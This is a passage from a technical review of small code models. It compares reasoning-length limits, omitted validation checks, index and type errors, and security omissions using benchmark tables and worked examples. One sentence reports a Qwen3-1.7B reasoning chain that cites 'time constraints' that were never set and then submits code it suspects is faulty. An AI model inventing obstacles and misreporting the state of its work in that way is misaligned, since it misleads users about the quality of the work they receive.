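With its best limit, CodeReason-7B's pass@1 rose by almost 20 percentage points, averaged over the six settings. So on roughly one task in five, the model could write a working program but had failed to do so without the limit. Qwen3-8B, OLMo3-7B and Llama-R1-8B also beat their normal scores. Token use per correct answer fell too, from about 300,000 to 61,000 for Llama-R1-8B.

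No single reasoning limit suited every model. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning, while the larger Qwen3 models kept improving on contest problems as the limit rose. Twist and colleagues picked each model's best limit after seeing the scores, so someone who had to choose in advance would probably gain less.

### Reasoning under a 512-token limit

Many small models run with far less than 32,000 tokens. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) allowed only 512 for reasoning and code together. They gave each model a task either unchanged or preceded by a comment telling it to think step by step before implementing. They tested the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which had learned only to continue text, and the Instruct version, which was further trained to follow instructions.

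| Model | HumanEval, no comment | HumanEval, "step by step" | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B base | 9.8% | 23.2% | +13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct | 64.6% | 49.4% | −15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 84.1% | 83.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | 84.1% | 86.6% | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct | 67.7% | 65.9% | −1.8 |

The comment seriously harmed only the 1.5B Instruct model. One possible reason is that the extra reasoning used up the tokens the model needed for code. Its average output grew from 227 to 339 tokens, and the share of outputs that reached the limit without a complete block of code rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. None of those outputs passed. But the comment also lowered the share of complete answers that passed, from 66.7% to 52.3%.

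A short calculation shows how much each effect contributed. Let *t* be the share of outputs cut off and *q* the pass rate among the rest, with subscript 0 for the plain prompt and 1 for the prompt with the comment. Since no cut-off output passed, pass@1 is $(1-t)q$, and the loss divides into two parts:

$$\text{loss} = (t_1 - t_0)\,q_0 + (1 - t_1)(q_0 - q_1)$$

The first part, the loss from additional cut-off outputs, is 0.079 × 66.7, or about 5 points. The second, the loss from worse code in complete answers, is 0.909 × 14.4, or about 13 points. They add up to about 18 points, 3 more than the measured loss of 15.2.

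The published figures are slightly inconsistent. The pass rates for complete answers imply 108 correct programs without the comment and 78 with it, but the overall scores imply 106 and 81. If the overall scores are right, worse code lowered the score by about 10 points and cut-off output lowered it by about 5. Ghoshal and colleagues likewise attribute roughly a third of the loss to cut-off output.

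Most of the harm came from something other than running out of tokens, and the estimate of that part may be too low. If the model writes more on difficult tasks, the token limit would have cut off some of the hardest ones, which should have raised the pass rate among the complete answers. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that instruction training taught the model to write explanations, which compete with the code.

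The DeepSeek model fits that account. It is slightly smaller than the Qwen model, but the comment lengthened its outputs by only 2 tokens on average and had no significant effect on its score. A request to reason therefore does not necessarily hurt a small model's performance. The limit also affected the larger Qwen models less. At 14B, 71.7% of the outputs that reached the limit already contained a complete block of code.

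The base model's gain is harder to interpret. With the comment, its outputs became shorter, and 34% of the complete ones passed, up from 19%. But its starting score of 9.8% on HumanEval is oddly low for a model that passed 43.8% of MBPP, and the 14B base model scored only 15.9%. These low scores suggest that the base models had trouble formatting the answer or ending it, and the comment may have helped with that more than with the reasoning.

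### Cutting a finished chain in half

How much a model loses by stopping its reasoning early depends on what the rest of the chain would have added. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, tested this on 3,464 finished chains from four reasoning models. They gave Qwen3-32B the first 25%, 50% or 75% of each chain and had it write the program with its own reasoning switched off. For comparison, it also wrote a program from each full chain.

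The programming tasks came from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, in which a program must solve a problem from the original collection and then use that solution in a harder one. Keeping half the chain caused no statistically significant drop for any model. The largest drop was from 79.3% to 76.2%, for QwQ-32B's chains on HumanEval Pro. The team also ran the test on 328 real software bugs, but success rates were below 9% even with the full chain, too low to show much about the effect of shortening it.

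This result does not rule out a modest loss. Huang and colleagues ran 180 significance tests and corrected for the number, so no result could count as significant unless at least one p-value was below about 0.0003. To reach that threshold on the 164 tasks of HumanEval Pro, a model with a shortened chain would have had to fail at least 13 tasks it solved with the full chain and solve no new ones, a drop of nearly 8 points. Cutting the chain in half lowered the pass rate in seven of the eight comparisons on programming tasks, and the average drop across all eight was 1.4 points.

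Even the full chain helped only a little on these tasks. Qwen3-32B passed 71.1% of HumanEval Pro with no reasoning. Given its own stored chains, it passed 72.0% with a quarter of the chain, 74.2% with half and 76.8% with all of it. The figure without reasoning comes from separate runs, but the comparison suggests that half the chain gave only about half the benefit.

All four models had 32B or 70B parameters, and a 32B model wrote every program. That model may have been able to fill in steps missing from the shortened chain, which a 1.5B or 7B model might not be able to do. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well a small model would write code from half a chain.

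In one example, Qwen3-32B was asked for a function that finds the two closest numbers in a list, and it wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line answer. The complete function appeared 211 tokens before the end of the reasoning chain, and the model spent the rest checking it. Huang and colleagues cut each chain soon after the first complete function appeared. The results ranged from a loss of 3 points for Qwen3-32B's chains on HumanEval Pro to a gain of 1.3 points for QwQ-32B's on MBPP Pro.

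More elaborate rules for deciding when to stop have not solved the problem. Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on five reasoning models and found that saving tokens without losing accuracy was difficult, particularly on coding and factual questions.

### Chains that close too soon

A model can end its own reasoning too early, perhaps without considering some requirement. Reasoning models often continue for too long instead. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) reports that every model tested wrote unnecessary steps in more than half of the samples. In one case, a model reached the right answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452 before stopping. A 1.5B model and Qwen3-8B were about equally prone to writing unnecessary steps.

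That result applies less well to code. A mathematics problem usually has one answer, and any reasoning after it is likely to be redundant. The first draft of a program may handle ordinary inputs but fail on an empty list, so further reasoning can still be useful.

Some evidence suggests that models also stop reasoning too soon on hard problems. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) tested two small reasoning models on mathematics and found that their responses were usually longest on questions of middling difficulty and shorter on the hardest ones. A model that judged difficulty well would reason longest on the hardest questions. The two models did write more on moderately harder questions, so they could detect some differences in difficulty.

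Halim and colleagues collected 1,150 reasoning chains from five models working on 230 Python tasks from real projects. Two annotators marked which of 15 actions each chain included, such as recalling a library or identifying an edge case. DeepSeek-R1-7B tended to reason linearly, most commonly by restating the task, noting the constraints, recalling knowledge, laying out the program's logic and then declaring the solution finished.

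DeepSeek-R1-7B compared solutions, noticed ambiguities, identified edge cases and explored alternatives much less often than the Qwen3 models and QwQ-32B. Each of these four actions appeared in 15% to 46% of its reasoning chains, and in more than 80% of theirs. Qwen3-1.7B has about a quarter as many parameters as DeepSeek-R1-7B but reasoned much like the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, so size does not explain the difference. Halim and colleagues think this is probably because the two model families learned from different examples of reasoning.

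Qwen3-1.7B also passed more of the tasks than DeepSeek-R1-7B (21.3% compared with 15.2%), but its fuller reasoning chains may not be the reason. DeepSeek-R1-7B was built from a model specialized in mathematics, which may have put it at a disadvantage in programming. Qwen3-1.7B also scored slightly higher, 24.8%, with its reasoning switched off, so mentioning edge cases in the chain evidently does not guarantee a better program.

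Some tasks have no edge cases that matter, so a chain that mentions none may not have ended early. One of Qwen3-1.7B's chains is a clearer case of stopping early. The model wrote that its code might read a time incorrectly and that "it's the best I can do under time constraints", although the prompt had set no time limit. It then submitted the code anyway.

Large models leave out requirements too. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, had 21 people assess the reasoning of six models, including the 671B DeepSeek-R1, on 100 BigCodeBench tasks. Incomplete reasoning was the most common fault, at 44.5% of the problems they classified, with missing edge cases alone accounting for 32.17%. The models were prompted to write numbered steps and wrote only about six per task, so these chains were not quite their natural reasoning. The models may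 have considered some of the missing edge cases but left them out of this short version.

The strongest evidence that training can make reasoning stop early comes from an experiment that kept each model's size fixed. Twist and colleagues further trained four reasoning models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate reasoning. They repeatedly tested the models on chemistry, mathematics and code during this training.

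The models soon began to skip their reasoning and answer directly. In several settings, the share of responses with a valid chain of reasoning fell sharply, but accuracy on those responses stayed high, so the models could still reason well but did so less often. When the team changed the training so that it no longer rewarded skipping the chain, the models kept much of their reasoning.

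## Omitted validation steps

Many complaints about small models' programs concern missing checks, such as the test for an empty list in the price example. Counting these omissions requires a rule for which checks a program needed, because a programmer can always add one more.

### What counts as an omitted check

A program has an omitted check when the task or plan specifies how the program should respond to a situation, some permitted input leads to that situation, and nothing in the program produces the required response.

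A program can meet a requirement without an explicit check. If the price-averaging program divides the total by `max(len(prices), 1)`, it returns zero for an empty list, so no validation step is missing. A check that compares the wrong values is an error, but it doesn't count as an omission.

| Kind of check | Price-averaging example | Omitted check if the code lacks it? |
|---|---|---|
| Required by the task | The task description includes "return 0 for an empty list" | Yes |
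| Named only in the plan | The rule for an empty list appears in the plan but not in the task | Yes |
| Defensive | Neither the task nor the plan mentions text among the prices | No |
| Caller's responsibility | The task description promises at least one price | No |

A program can omit a check that appears only in the plan and still pass every hidden test, because the tests usually follow the task description.

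Some cases are harder to classify. If neither the task nor the plan mentions an empty list, it may be acceptable for the price-averaging program to crash on one, since Python's `statistics.mean` also raises an error when it has no data. If a hidden test requires zero, the program fails because of a gap in the task description.

Equal elements create a different ambiguity. The second-smallest number in [1, 1] is 1 if duplicates count separately, but doesn't exist if only distinct values count. A worked example in the task description can show which reading is intended, and a program that doesn't follow that reading has then omitted a check.

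Inputs of the wrong type cause the most disagreement. Lim, Hahn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Respect Contracts?* that `has_dup`, a function that looks for duplicates in a list of numbers, should reject any input other than a list of integers, even though this rule is only implicit. But a simple version given `['2', 2]` reports no duplicates, which is arguably right, because Python treats the text `'2'` and the number `2` as different values. The type check is defensive unless the task or plan asks for it.

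### The missing test for infinity

Jin and colleagues illustrated truncated reasoning with task 90 in HumanEval, which is to return the second-smallest element of a list of integers, or None if there is no such element. The task's examples include [1, 1], for which the answer is None.

A common solution keeps track of the two smallest values so far and starts both at infinity, which is larger than any number in the list. The 32B model's program ended by testing whether the second value was still infinity and, if so, returning None. The 7B model's program lacked that test. This short function has the same fault:

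```python
def next_smallest(lst):
    smallest = second = float('inf')
    for x in lst:
        if x < smallest:
            second = smallest
            smallest = x
        elif smallest < x < second:
            second = x
    return second
```

| List | After the first number | After the second number | Result | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | smallest 1, second infinity | smallest 1, second 2 | 2 | 2 |
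| [1, 1] | smallest 1, second infinity | smallest 1, second infinity | infinity | None |

With [1, 1], the second 1 is neither smaller nor larger than the smallest value, so neither branch runs and `second` stays at infinity. Checking at the start for fewer than two elements would fix the result for an empty list but not for [1, 1].

The function doesn't crash, because Python treats infinity as an ordinary number. If another part of the program checks whether the result is above 100, the comparison is true and the error spreads. If the function had returned None, the same comparison would have stopped the program with an error message.

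The missing test belongs just before the final return statement, which the function needs to give the right answer for ordinary lists. The 7B model apparently skipped the test and then finished the program.

### Why tests can miss it

HumanEval's tests caught this fault, but a weaker set could easily have missed it. A single test with [1, 2] runs every line of the function above, since the 1 takes the first branch and the 2 takes the second. Line coverage, a common measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program, would be 100% despite the missing line, because it counts only lines that exist.

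Random inputs are not much help either. If a tester draws *n* numbers from *m* equally likely values, the probability that they are all the same is

$$P(\text{all equal}) = m^{\,1-n}$$

The chance that five random whole numbers between 1 and 100 are all equal is 1 in 100 million. To find the fault, the tester has to think of trying equal elements or use a method that deliberately generates unusual lists.

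This weakness in HumanEval and MBPP led to EvalPlus in 2023. *PaT* (2026), a paper on code generation, explains that EvalPlus automatically generates extra tests to catch faults in subtler edge cases. The EvalPlus developers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests and tried 26 models. Pass rates fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The drop shows how many faulty programs the original tests had accepted, but it covers every kind of fault that the new tests exposed, not only omitted checks.

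### Input contracts

Lim and colleagues point out that HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the EvalPlus extensions of the two benchmarks, still discard any input that violates a precondition. A precondition is something that must be true before a function runs, such as a list having at least one element. A function's contract consists of its preconditions, its postconditions, which must be true when it finishes, and its invariants, which must stay true throughout. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes such a contract before any code.

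Programmers disagree about what a function should do when a precondition fails. According to *Contract Programming*, part of the documentation for the D programming language, a program that breaks a contract has entered an undefined state. On that view, the caller is at fault and the function need not respond sensibly. Lim and colleagues expect the function to detect and reject the bad input. Either policy can work, but a model can follow Lim and colleagues' stricter policy only if the prompt makes clear that it applies.

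To test whether programs reject bad inputs, Lim and colleagues generate inputs that break chosen conditions and satisfy the rest. For example, a function might require that a radius *r* is a decimal number, that *r* is greater than zero, and that a height *h* is greater than zero. The input *r* = −2.5, *h* = 5 breaks only the second condition. With *n* conditions there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to break, or seven in this example. A solver, which is software that finds values satisfying a set of logical rules, discards the impossible combinations and produces an input for each of the others. The program under test passes only if it raises an appropriate error.

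They also compare the program's assertions, the lines that stop it when a condition is false, with a list of required ones:

$$\text{assertion alignment recall} = \frac{\text{required assertions that the program covers}}{\text{all required assertions}}$$

If `has_dup` checks that its input is a list but not that the elements are integers, it scores one-half. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the share of required checks that the program lacks, which is close to a direct measure of omission. But this share may overstate omission if a program rejects bad input without using an assertion.

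Lim and colleagues found that models followed contracts much better when the prompt included an example violation of each condition than when it only described the conditions. The descriptions already contained the rules, so missing information doesn't explain all of the omissions.

Models also have trouble working out contracts. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested 24 models on turning descriptions of programs into formal preconditions and postconditions. The five best models were all proprietary and the five worst were all open. Even the best open models averaged only 0.47 for contracts accepted on the first attempt. Many of the errors came from ambiguous or implicit wording in the descriptions. Some wrong contracts looked right and would have passed human-written tests, and automatically generated tests were critical in rejecting them.

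Leaving out preconditions can make an otherwise reasonable contract useless. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), models that wrote only postconditions for HumanEval+ tasks passed the benchmark's tests 73.6% to 89.0% of the time, but a formal verifier judged only 11.5% to 13.0% of the results sound. When models wrote full contracts, 66.7% to 81.1% were sound. The preconditions restricted the verifier to inputs the function was meant to handle.

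### Checks missing from the reasoning

A model that writes its own reasoning may omit a check from both the reasoning and the code. The human ratings collected by Xue and colleagues are the most detailed evidence of how often this happens.

The annotators, graduate students with about ten minutes of training, listed each task's requirements, then marked which ones the chain addressed and noted any edge cases the chain missed. Three people rated each chain, and their agreement on completeness was good (0.86, where 1 is perfect). However, the stated workload is inconsistent, because 21 annotators rating 10 tasks each could have covered only 70 of the 100 tasks three times.

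The six models wrote one chain per task, 600 in all, and the published percentages correspond to these numbers of chains:

| Problem in the reasoning | Chains | Share of all 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Any completeness problem | 267 | 44.5% |
| Missing edge case | 193 | 32.2% |
| Missing validation of values | 104 | 17.3% |
| Missing boundary condition | 43 | 7.2% |

Edge cases here include value validation, boundary conditions, file problems, and limits on memory or other resources.

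The 193 chains with missing edge cases probably include many that lacked only a defensive check. In task 1082, for example, the program must convert scores to numbers, rank the grades and calculate a correlation, returning "not a number" if the table has fewer than two rows. The annotators faulted a chain for not considering missing columns, non-numeric scores or values lost in conversion. The task description, as Xue and colleagues summarize it, does not require the program to handle any of these.

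The scores for explicit requirements support this reading. Four of the six models addressed 96% to 99% of these requirements on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worst, at 83%, partly because its reasoning often stopped mid-sentence. Xue and colleagues conclude that the models usually cover explicit requirements and overlook implicit ones. Implicit requirements may still matter to a user, but missing one is weaker evidence that a model dropped something it was told to do.

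More complete reasoning was only weakly associated with working code. The rank correlation between completeness and failure was −0.219 on the 14 hard tasks and −0.096 on the other 86, where −1 would mean that less complete reasoning always failed more often. A model can evidently write a correct program without mentioning every requirement in its reasoning.

Xue and colleagues then reran failed attempts, asking for reasoning chains 10% to 100% longer. On task 889, filling in missing values in a data file, one model had originally written six steps. With nine steps, it wrote a program that passed. The new program added an early return for an empty file, propagated the error for a nonexistent file, and limited the calculation to numeric columns.

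But longer reasoning did not help consistently. Success rates rose at some lengths and fell at others, and the useful lengths differed between models. Some of the gains may have come from trying again. Xue and colleagues also found that o3-mini could correct earlier failures without any guidance about what had gone wrong.

Shortening had a clearer effect on task 1128. Cutting the chain from seven steps to four removed the steps for reading the input file, writing the output file and returning its location, and the program failed. Shortening a chain can therefore remove central parts of a task, not just edge cases. On the 86 ordinary tasks, models could often lose 10% to 30% of their steps and still succeed. On the hard tasks, most models could not lose even 10%, but each had originally passed only two to five of those tasks.

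The smallest model of known size in this study has 32B parameters, so the study cannot show whether small models miss more checks than large ones.

### Predicting what code does with unusual inputs

A model might leave out a check because it does not understand how code behaves with an unusual input. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested this understanding by giving models 427 finished programs from HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench and asking what each program would return. Each came with five regular inputs, five edge-case inputs (such as empty strings or the largest permitted values) and two invalid inputs that should cause an error.

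The four models were DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and an OpenAI model that the paper calls o4-mini in some places and GPT-4o in others. Adding up their failures gives the following rates:

| Type of input | Predictions | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 8,540 | 503 | 5.9% |
| Edge case | 8,540 | 921 | 10.8% |
| Invalid | 3,416 | 292 | 8.5% |

All four models failed more often on edge cases than on regular inputs, by factors ranging from 1.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet to 3.8 for the OpenAI model. Even so, the models were right about nine times in ten, so they can usually predict what a program will do with a given edge case. Writing a check is harder in one respect, because the model must first identify the edge case.

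About half of the edge-case failures were calculation errors, such as miscounting a list of 100 items as 96, and had little to do with checks. Edge-case inputs are often very long or contain very large numbers. Only about 6% of the failures came from skipping statements in the program. In one error that does resemble the second-smallest problem, Gemini took the sum of negative and positive infinity to be zero, when Python gives "not a number".

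Abdollahi and colleagues excluded small models because they wanted models built for multi-step reasoning. A 7B model may be much worse at predicting what happens to [1, 1], but we can't tell from this study.

### Security checks in small and large models

Many security faults are missing checks, so security tests allow a comparison across model sizes. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on programming tasks, checking separately whether the code worked and whether it was secure. They turned each of 792 single-prompt tasks into three conversations of three requests each, in which the user adds features, changes the request or asks for the code to be reorganized. The tests apply to the final program.

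The table shows Qwen2.5-Coder's results on the single-prompt tasks. The last column, calculated from the other two columns, is the share of working programs that failed a security test.

| Model size | Working and secure | Working but insecure | Insecure share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 73% |
| 3B | 12.9% | 10.8% | 46% |
| 7B | 19.3% | 9.3% | 33% |
| 14B | 27.2% | 7.3% | 21% |
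| 32B | 36.2% | 7.8% | 18% |

The share of working programs that are insecure falls steadily with model size up to 32B and then levels off, at 17% for GPT-5 and 20% for Claude Opus 4. With reasoning switched off, the share for Qwen3 models also falls, from 73% at 0.6B to 23% at 14B. Working programs from small models are therefore more likely to lack some protection that the task needs.

Security test results are an inexact measure of omitted checks, because a program can also fail by using a dangerous function, and small models may solve a different mix of tasks from large ones. The results are still better evidence of a size effect than Jin and colleagues' count of logic divergence, in which the large models had slightly more cases than the small ones.

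Rawal and colleagues describe one omission by Qwen3-8B in detail. The model had to write a function that signs a message using a hashing algorithm, which turns data into a short fingerprint. The function had to raise an error if the caller chose an unsupported or insecure algorithm. The model included this check when it received the whole task in a single prompt.

In the conversation, the first two requests asked for a fixed, secure algorithm. The third asked for a version that would accept any supported algorithm and repeated the rule against insecure ones. Qwen3-8B's new program had no check to reject insecure algorithms, so it accepted them. The third request included the rule, so the task clearly required the missing check.

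With reasoning switched on, the same model included the check. Its first plan was to reject any algorithm not on a list of supported ones. That list included weak algorithms such as MD5, so the program would have had the same fault as the earlier one. The model then went back over the request and added a second list of algorithms to reject, to meet the separate rule about insecure algorithms. The resulting program passed all its tests.

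OpenAI's o3, a larger model, also left out a check in a similar conversation, though this case is less clear. It wrote a function for a chat room that had to reject messages exceeding "established limits". The program limited the number of messages in a room but not the size of each message, although the version o3 wrote from a single prompt had checked for overly large messages. The task description never specified which limits applied, so the missing size check may have been defensive rather than required.

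Conversations could cause omissions partly because they are longer than single prompts. To test this, Rawal and colleagues put two unrelated requests before the original task. Most models did about as well as they had with the single prompt, but Qwen3-8B lost about 6 points, compared with 8 in conversations where the user changed the request. For this small model, the extra text alone may explain much of the loss.

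Reasoning usually helped small models less than it did in the hashing example. On average across the three kinds of conversation, it raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure from 18.1% to 19.6% for Qwen3-8B, and from 16.1% to 16.4% for Qwen3-4B.

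## Unsafe array indexing and type errors

Many programs that lack a check fail by using an index outside a list or by applying an operation to the wrong type of value. Jin and colleagues put both faults in one class, which made up 107 of their 174 split results. The same mistake can stop a program, give a wrong answer or corrupt memory depending on the language, so error counts from different languages are hard to compare.

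### What an index out of range does

Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so a list of two items has indexes 0 and 1. Reading or writing index 2 raises an IndexError, which stops the program unless other code handles it. Negative indexes count back from the end, so −1 is the last item. A program that subtracts too much from an index may read an item from the wrong end of the list without raising an error.

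Java throws an exception for any index below zero or past the end of the array, and Rust also checks each access and stops the program if the index is out of range. C doesn't check, and neither does the usual square-bracket indexing in C++. In both languages an out-of-range access is undefined behavior, meaning the language standard puts no limit on what the program may do next. In practice, the program usually reads or overwrites memory next to the array, and it may crash immediately, much later or not at all.

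Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, give an example in Java, where a loop reads `dp[i-2]` while `i` is still 1. Java stops the program at `dp[-1]`, but Python would continue. For example, suppose a Python program counts the ways to climb a staircase one or two steps at a time. The count for each step is the sum of the previous two, and the correct counts for steps 0 to 3 are 1, 1, 2 and 3. This loop starts one step too early:

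```python
for i in range(1, 4):
    dp[i] = dp[i-1] + dp[i-2]
```

| Starting list | Result in Python | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 0, 0, 0] | [1, 1, 2, 3] | Yes |
| [1, 1, 1, 1] | [1, 2, 3, 5] | No |

When `i` is 1, Python adds the last item in the list. That item is zero in the first list, so the program still gives the right answer and passes its tests. In the second list it is 1, so every later count is wrong. Java would stop with an error in both cases, and C would add whatever number was in memory just before the array.

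### Type errors at run time and compile time

Python checks types only when it carries out an operation. Squaring the text `'3'` raises a TypeError, but `'3' * 2` gives `'33'`, and comparing `'3'` with the number 3 gives false. A silent mismatch like the last one broke the delete button on the household-expenses page.

In a statically typed language such as Java, the compiler checks types before the program runs. Nogueira and colleagues show a Java program that applies the remainder operator for ordinary integers to a BigInteger, a type for very large whole numbers. The compiler rejects the whole program, even if that line would never run. A Python program with a similar fault can pass any test that doesn't reach the faulty line.

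Some type errors begin with a vague task. One task in the paper *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (2024) is to find the total and average volume of a list of cones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 wrote `r, h = cone`, which works if each cone is a pair such as `(3, 5)`, but the tests supplied dictionaries such as `{'radius': 3, 'height': 5}`. Unpacking a dictionary this way gives its keys, so `r` became the string `'radius'`, and the code failed when it tried to square `r` to calculate the volume.

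The description mentioned "their respective radii and heights" but not how the program would receive them, so the model had to guess. In a statically typed language, the function's declaration would normally specify this.

But static types seem to make little difference to a small model's score. Jin and colleagues also tested their models on a version of HumanEval in 12 languages. Without a plan, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 64.2% of tasks in the statically typed languages and 62.8% in the others. A structured plan raised the first score by 1.7 points and the second by 2.0. The 7B model doesn't follow the pattern Jin and colleagues report, that structured plans help more in statically typed languages because types narrow the choice of possible programs.

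### Inserting a number into a sorted list

Jin and colleagues' main example of a boundary error is a CodeHarmony task to insert an element into a sorted list at the correct position. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-5 both followed the plan's instruction to shift elements right. GPT-3.5-Turbo did this with `lst[index] = lst[index-1]`, which caused an IndexError.

If the program must insert 4 into [1, 3] and starts shifting at index 2, it first runs `lst[2] = lst[1]`, which fails because the list has no index 2. GPT-5 avoided this by first running `lst.append(None)`, which adds a placeholder at the end. The table shows how this works when inserting 4 and when inserting 2.

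| Step | Inserting 4 | Inserting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| Append a placeholder | [1, 3, None] | [1, 3, None] |
| `lst[2] = lst[1]` | [1, 3, 3] | [1, 3, 3] |
| Write the new number | [1, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

The 4 belongs at the end, so the shift is unnecessary and the program overwrites the copied 3. But without a placeholder, removing the shift would not fix the program, because `lst[2] = 4` would also fail.

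The instruction to shift elements right leaves out the step of growing the list. It would be enough for a C or Java array with a spare place at the end. A Python list has no place beyond its last item, so the code-writing model has to add the missing step itself. This failure differs from the one in the second-smallest task, where the plan included the check but the 7B model left it out.

Jin and colleagues attribute type and boundary errors to "insufficient capacity to decode constraint-handling logic embedded in reasoning". That explanation fits this case poorly if the plan did not contain the constraint. GPT-3.5-Turbo may have lacked the relevant knowledge of Python lists or failed to apply it. A more detailed plan could have avoided the problem by specifying a placeholder or Python's `insert` method, which makes room and shifts the elements in one step. The case is also weak evidence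 about small models, since GPT-3.5-Turbo may not be one.

### How models misjudge bounds

Models also make mistakes about bounds when they only have to read code. Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, asked an agent, a model that can search code and open files, whether particular array accesses were safe. In one C++ function, which searches a piece of text for a character from a position called `start`, the loop continues as long as this condition holds:

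```cpp
str[i] != 0 && i < len
```

C++ stores a zero after the last character of a string, so "cat" has length 3 but occupies indices 0 to 3. If `start` is 5, the program reads `str[5]` before comparing 5 with the length, because C++ evaluates the left side of `&&` first. Putting `i < len` on the left would fix the bug, since C++ skips the right side when the left is false.

In several runs, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash labeled the access safe because `i < len` keeps `i` within the text. Their answers cited the right test but didn't account for it running after the access. Other runs produced a correct answer, so the agent could work out the order, but not reliably.

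The second function returns `x[index]` if `index < len` and zero otherwise. If `len` is 3 and `index` is −1, the condition is true and the program reads memory before the start of the array. The pointer `x` could also be null and point to no array. One answer covered only the upper limit and concluded that the function prevented out-of-bounds access. The condition looks like a familiar, complete bounds check, so a model may accept it without trying a negative index. In Python, the same condition would also be true for −1, and `x[index]` would return the last item.

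Even the answer that Sistla and colleagues mark as correct has a mistake in its reasoning, although its verdict is right. It treats `index < len` as true when `index` is zero or more and `len` is negative, but a non-negative number can't be less than a negative one.

Sistla and colleagues propose translating a model's reasoning into formal statements that software can check. They tested this method on uninitialized variables and on whether two programs are equivalent, but not on array bounds. Their examples illustrate two ways of misjudging a bound but don't show how often models do this or whether small models do it more often than large ones.

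### Error counts in four compiled languages

Nogueira and colleagues examined a much larger set of errors, from 86,726 programs that either failed to compile or crashed. Seven models each wrote five programs for each of 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. The smallest model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and the others were three models of 14B to 16B, the 120B gpt-oss and two closed models. GPT-4.1-mini classified the errors and matched human labels 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and whether the program crashed or failed to compile.

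The table gives the results without step-by-step prompting. A program can have more than one compile error.

| Language | Crashes | Share out of bounds | Compile errors | Share type mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2,955 | 51.1% | 6,850 | 21.9% |
| C++ | 1,616 | 60.0% | 6,706 | 20.3% |
| Java | 4,051 | 45.5% | 3,611 | 43.0% |
| Rust | 5,700 | 28.1% | 12,942 | 43.4% |

Out-of-bounds access was the most common cause of crashes in every language except Rust, where numeric overflow came first with 44.0%. Part of this difference may be because Rust indexes cannot be negative, so subtracting 2 from an index of 1 causes an overflow before the program reaches the array. The same mistake in Java would count as out-of-bounds access.

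These percentages are shares of crashes, not of all programs. Each language had 57,785 first attempts, and at most 1.7% of the C++ programs and 3.2% of the Java programs crashed because of an out-of-bounds access. The study left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, including any C or C++ programs that read outside an array without crashing. In the hand-labeled sample, 22% of the C++ crashes that GPT-4.1-mini labeled out-of-bounds had another cause.

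The next table shows out-of-bounds crashes in Java and type mismatches in C++, the languages for which Nogueira and colleagues break down the results by model.

| Model | Java out-of-bounds crashes | Share of its Java crashes | C++ type mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 435 | 47.6% | 270 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 248 | 45.3% | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 460 | 49.8% | 569 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 343 | 44.4% | 198 |
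| gpt-oss-120b | 55 | 41.7% | 30 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 136 | 39.4% | 49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 168 | 40.3% | 15 |

Doubling the size of Qwen2.5-Coder from 7B to 14B cut out-of-bounds crashes by 43%. But the general-purpose Qwen2.5-14B had slightly more of these crashes than the 7B code model, and more than twice as many type mismatches. Training on code therefore seems to matter at least as much as size over this range.

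Out-of-bounds access caused a similar share of each model's crashes, even though the number of crashes varied widely. Larger models evidently make fewer errors of most kinds, so boundary errors are not a special weakness of small models. Jin and colleagues' results are consistent with this.

Boundary errors rose from 36.1% of crashes on the easiest problems to 48.3% on the hardest. Asking the models to reason step by step made little difference. In Java, out-of-bounds crashes fell by about 5%, from 1,845 to roughly 1,750, but the total number of crashes rose slightly.

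### Type and index errors in Python

For Python, *HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* counts every failure, including wrong answers. This table compares the instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that Jin and colleagues also used.

| Result | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 129 | 121 |
| NameError (an undefined name) | 22 | 28 |
| TypeError | 24 | 5 |
| IndexError | 5 | 3 |
| ValueError (right type, unsuitable value) | 6 | 5 |
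| Other | 3 | 2 |
| All failures | 189 | 164 |

Type errors account for 19 of the 25 extra failures by the 7B model. This gap is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001 in McNemar's test, regardless of how many tasks produced type errors in both models). Index errors are rare in both models. The base versions show a similar pattern. The 1.5B, 7B and 32B base models made 23, 21 and 8 type errors respectively, but only 5, 7 and 5 index errors.

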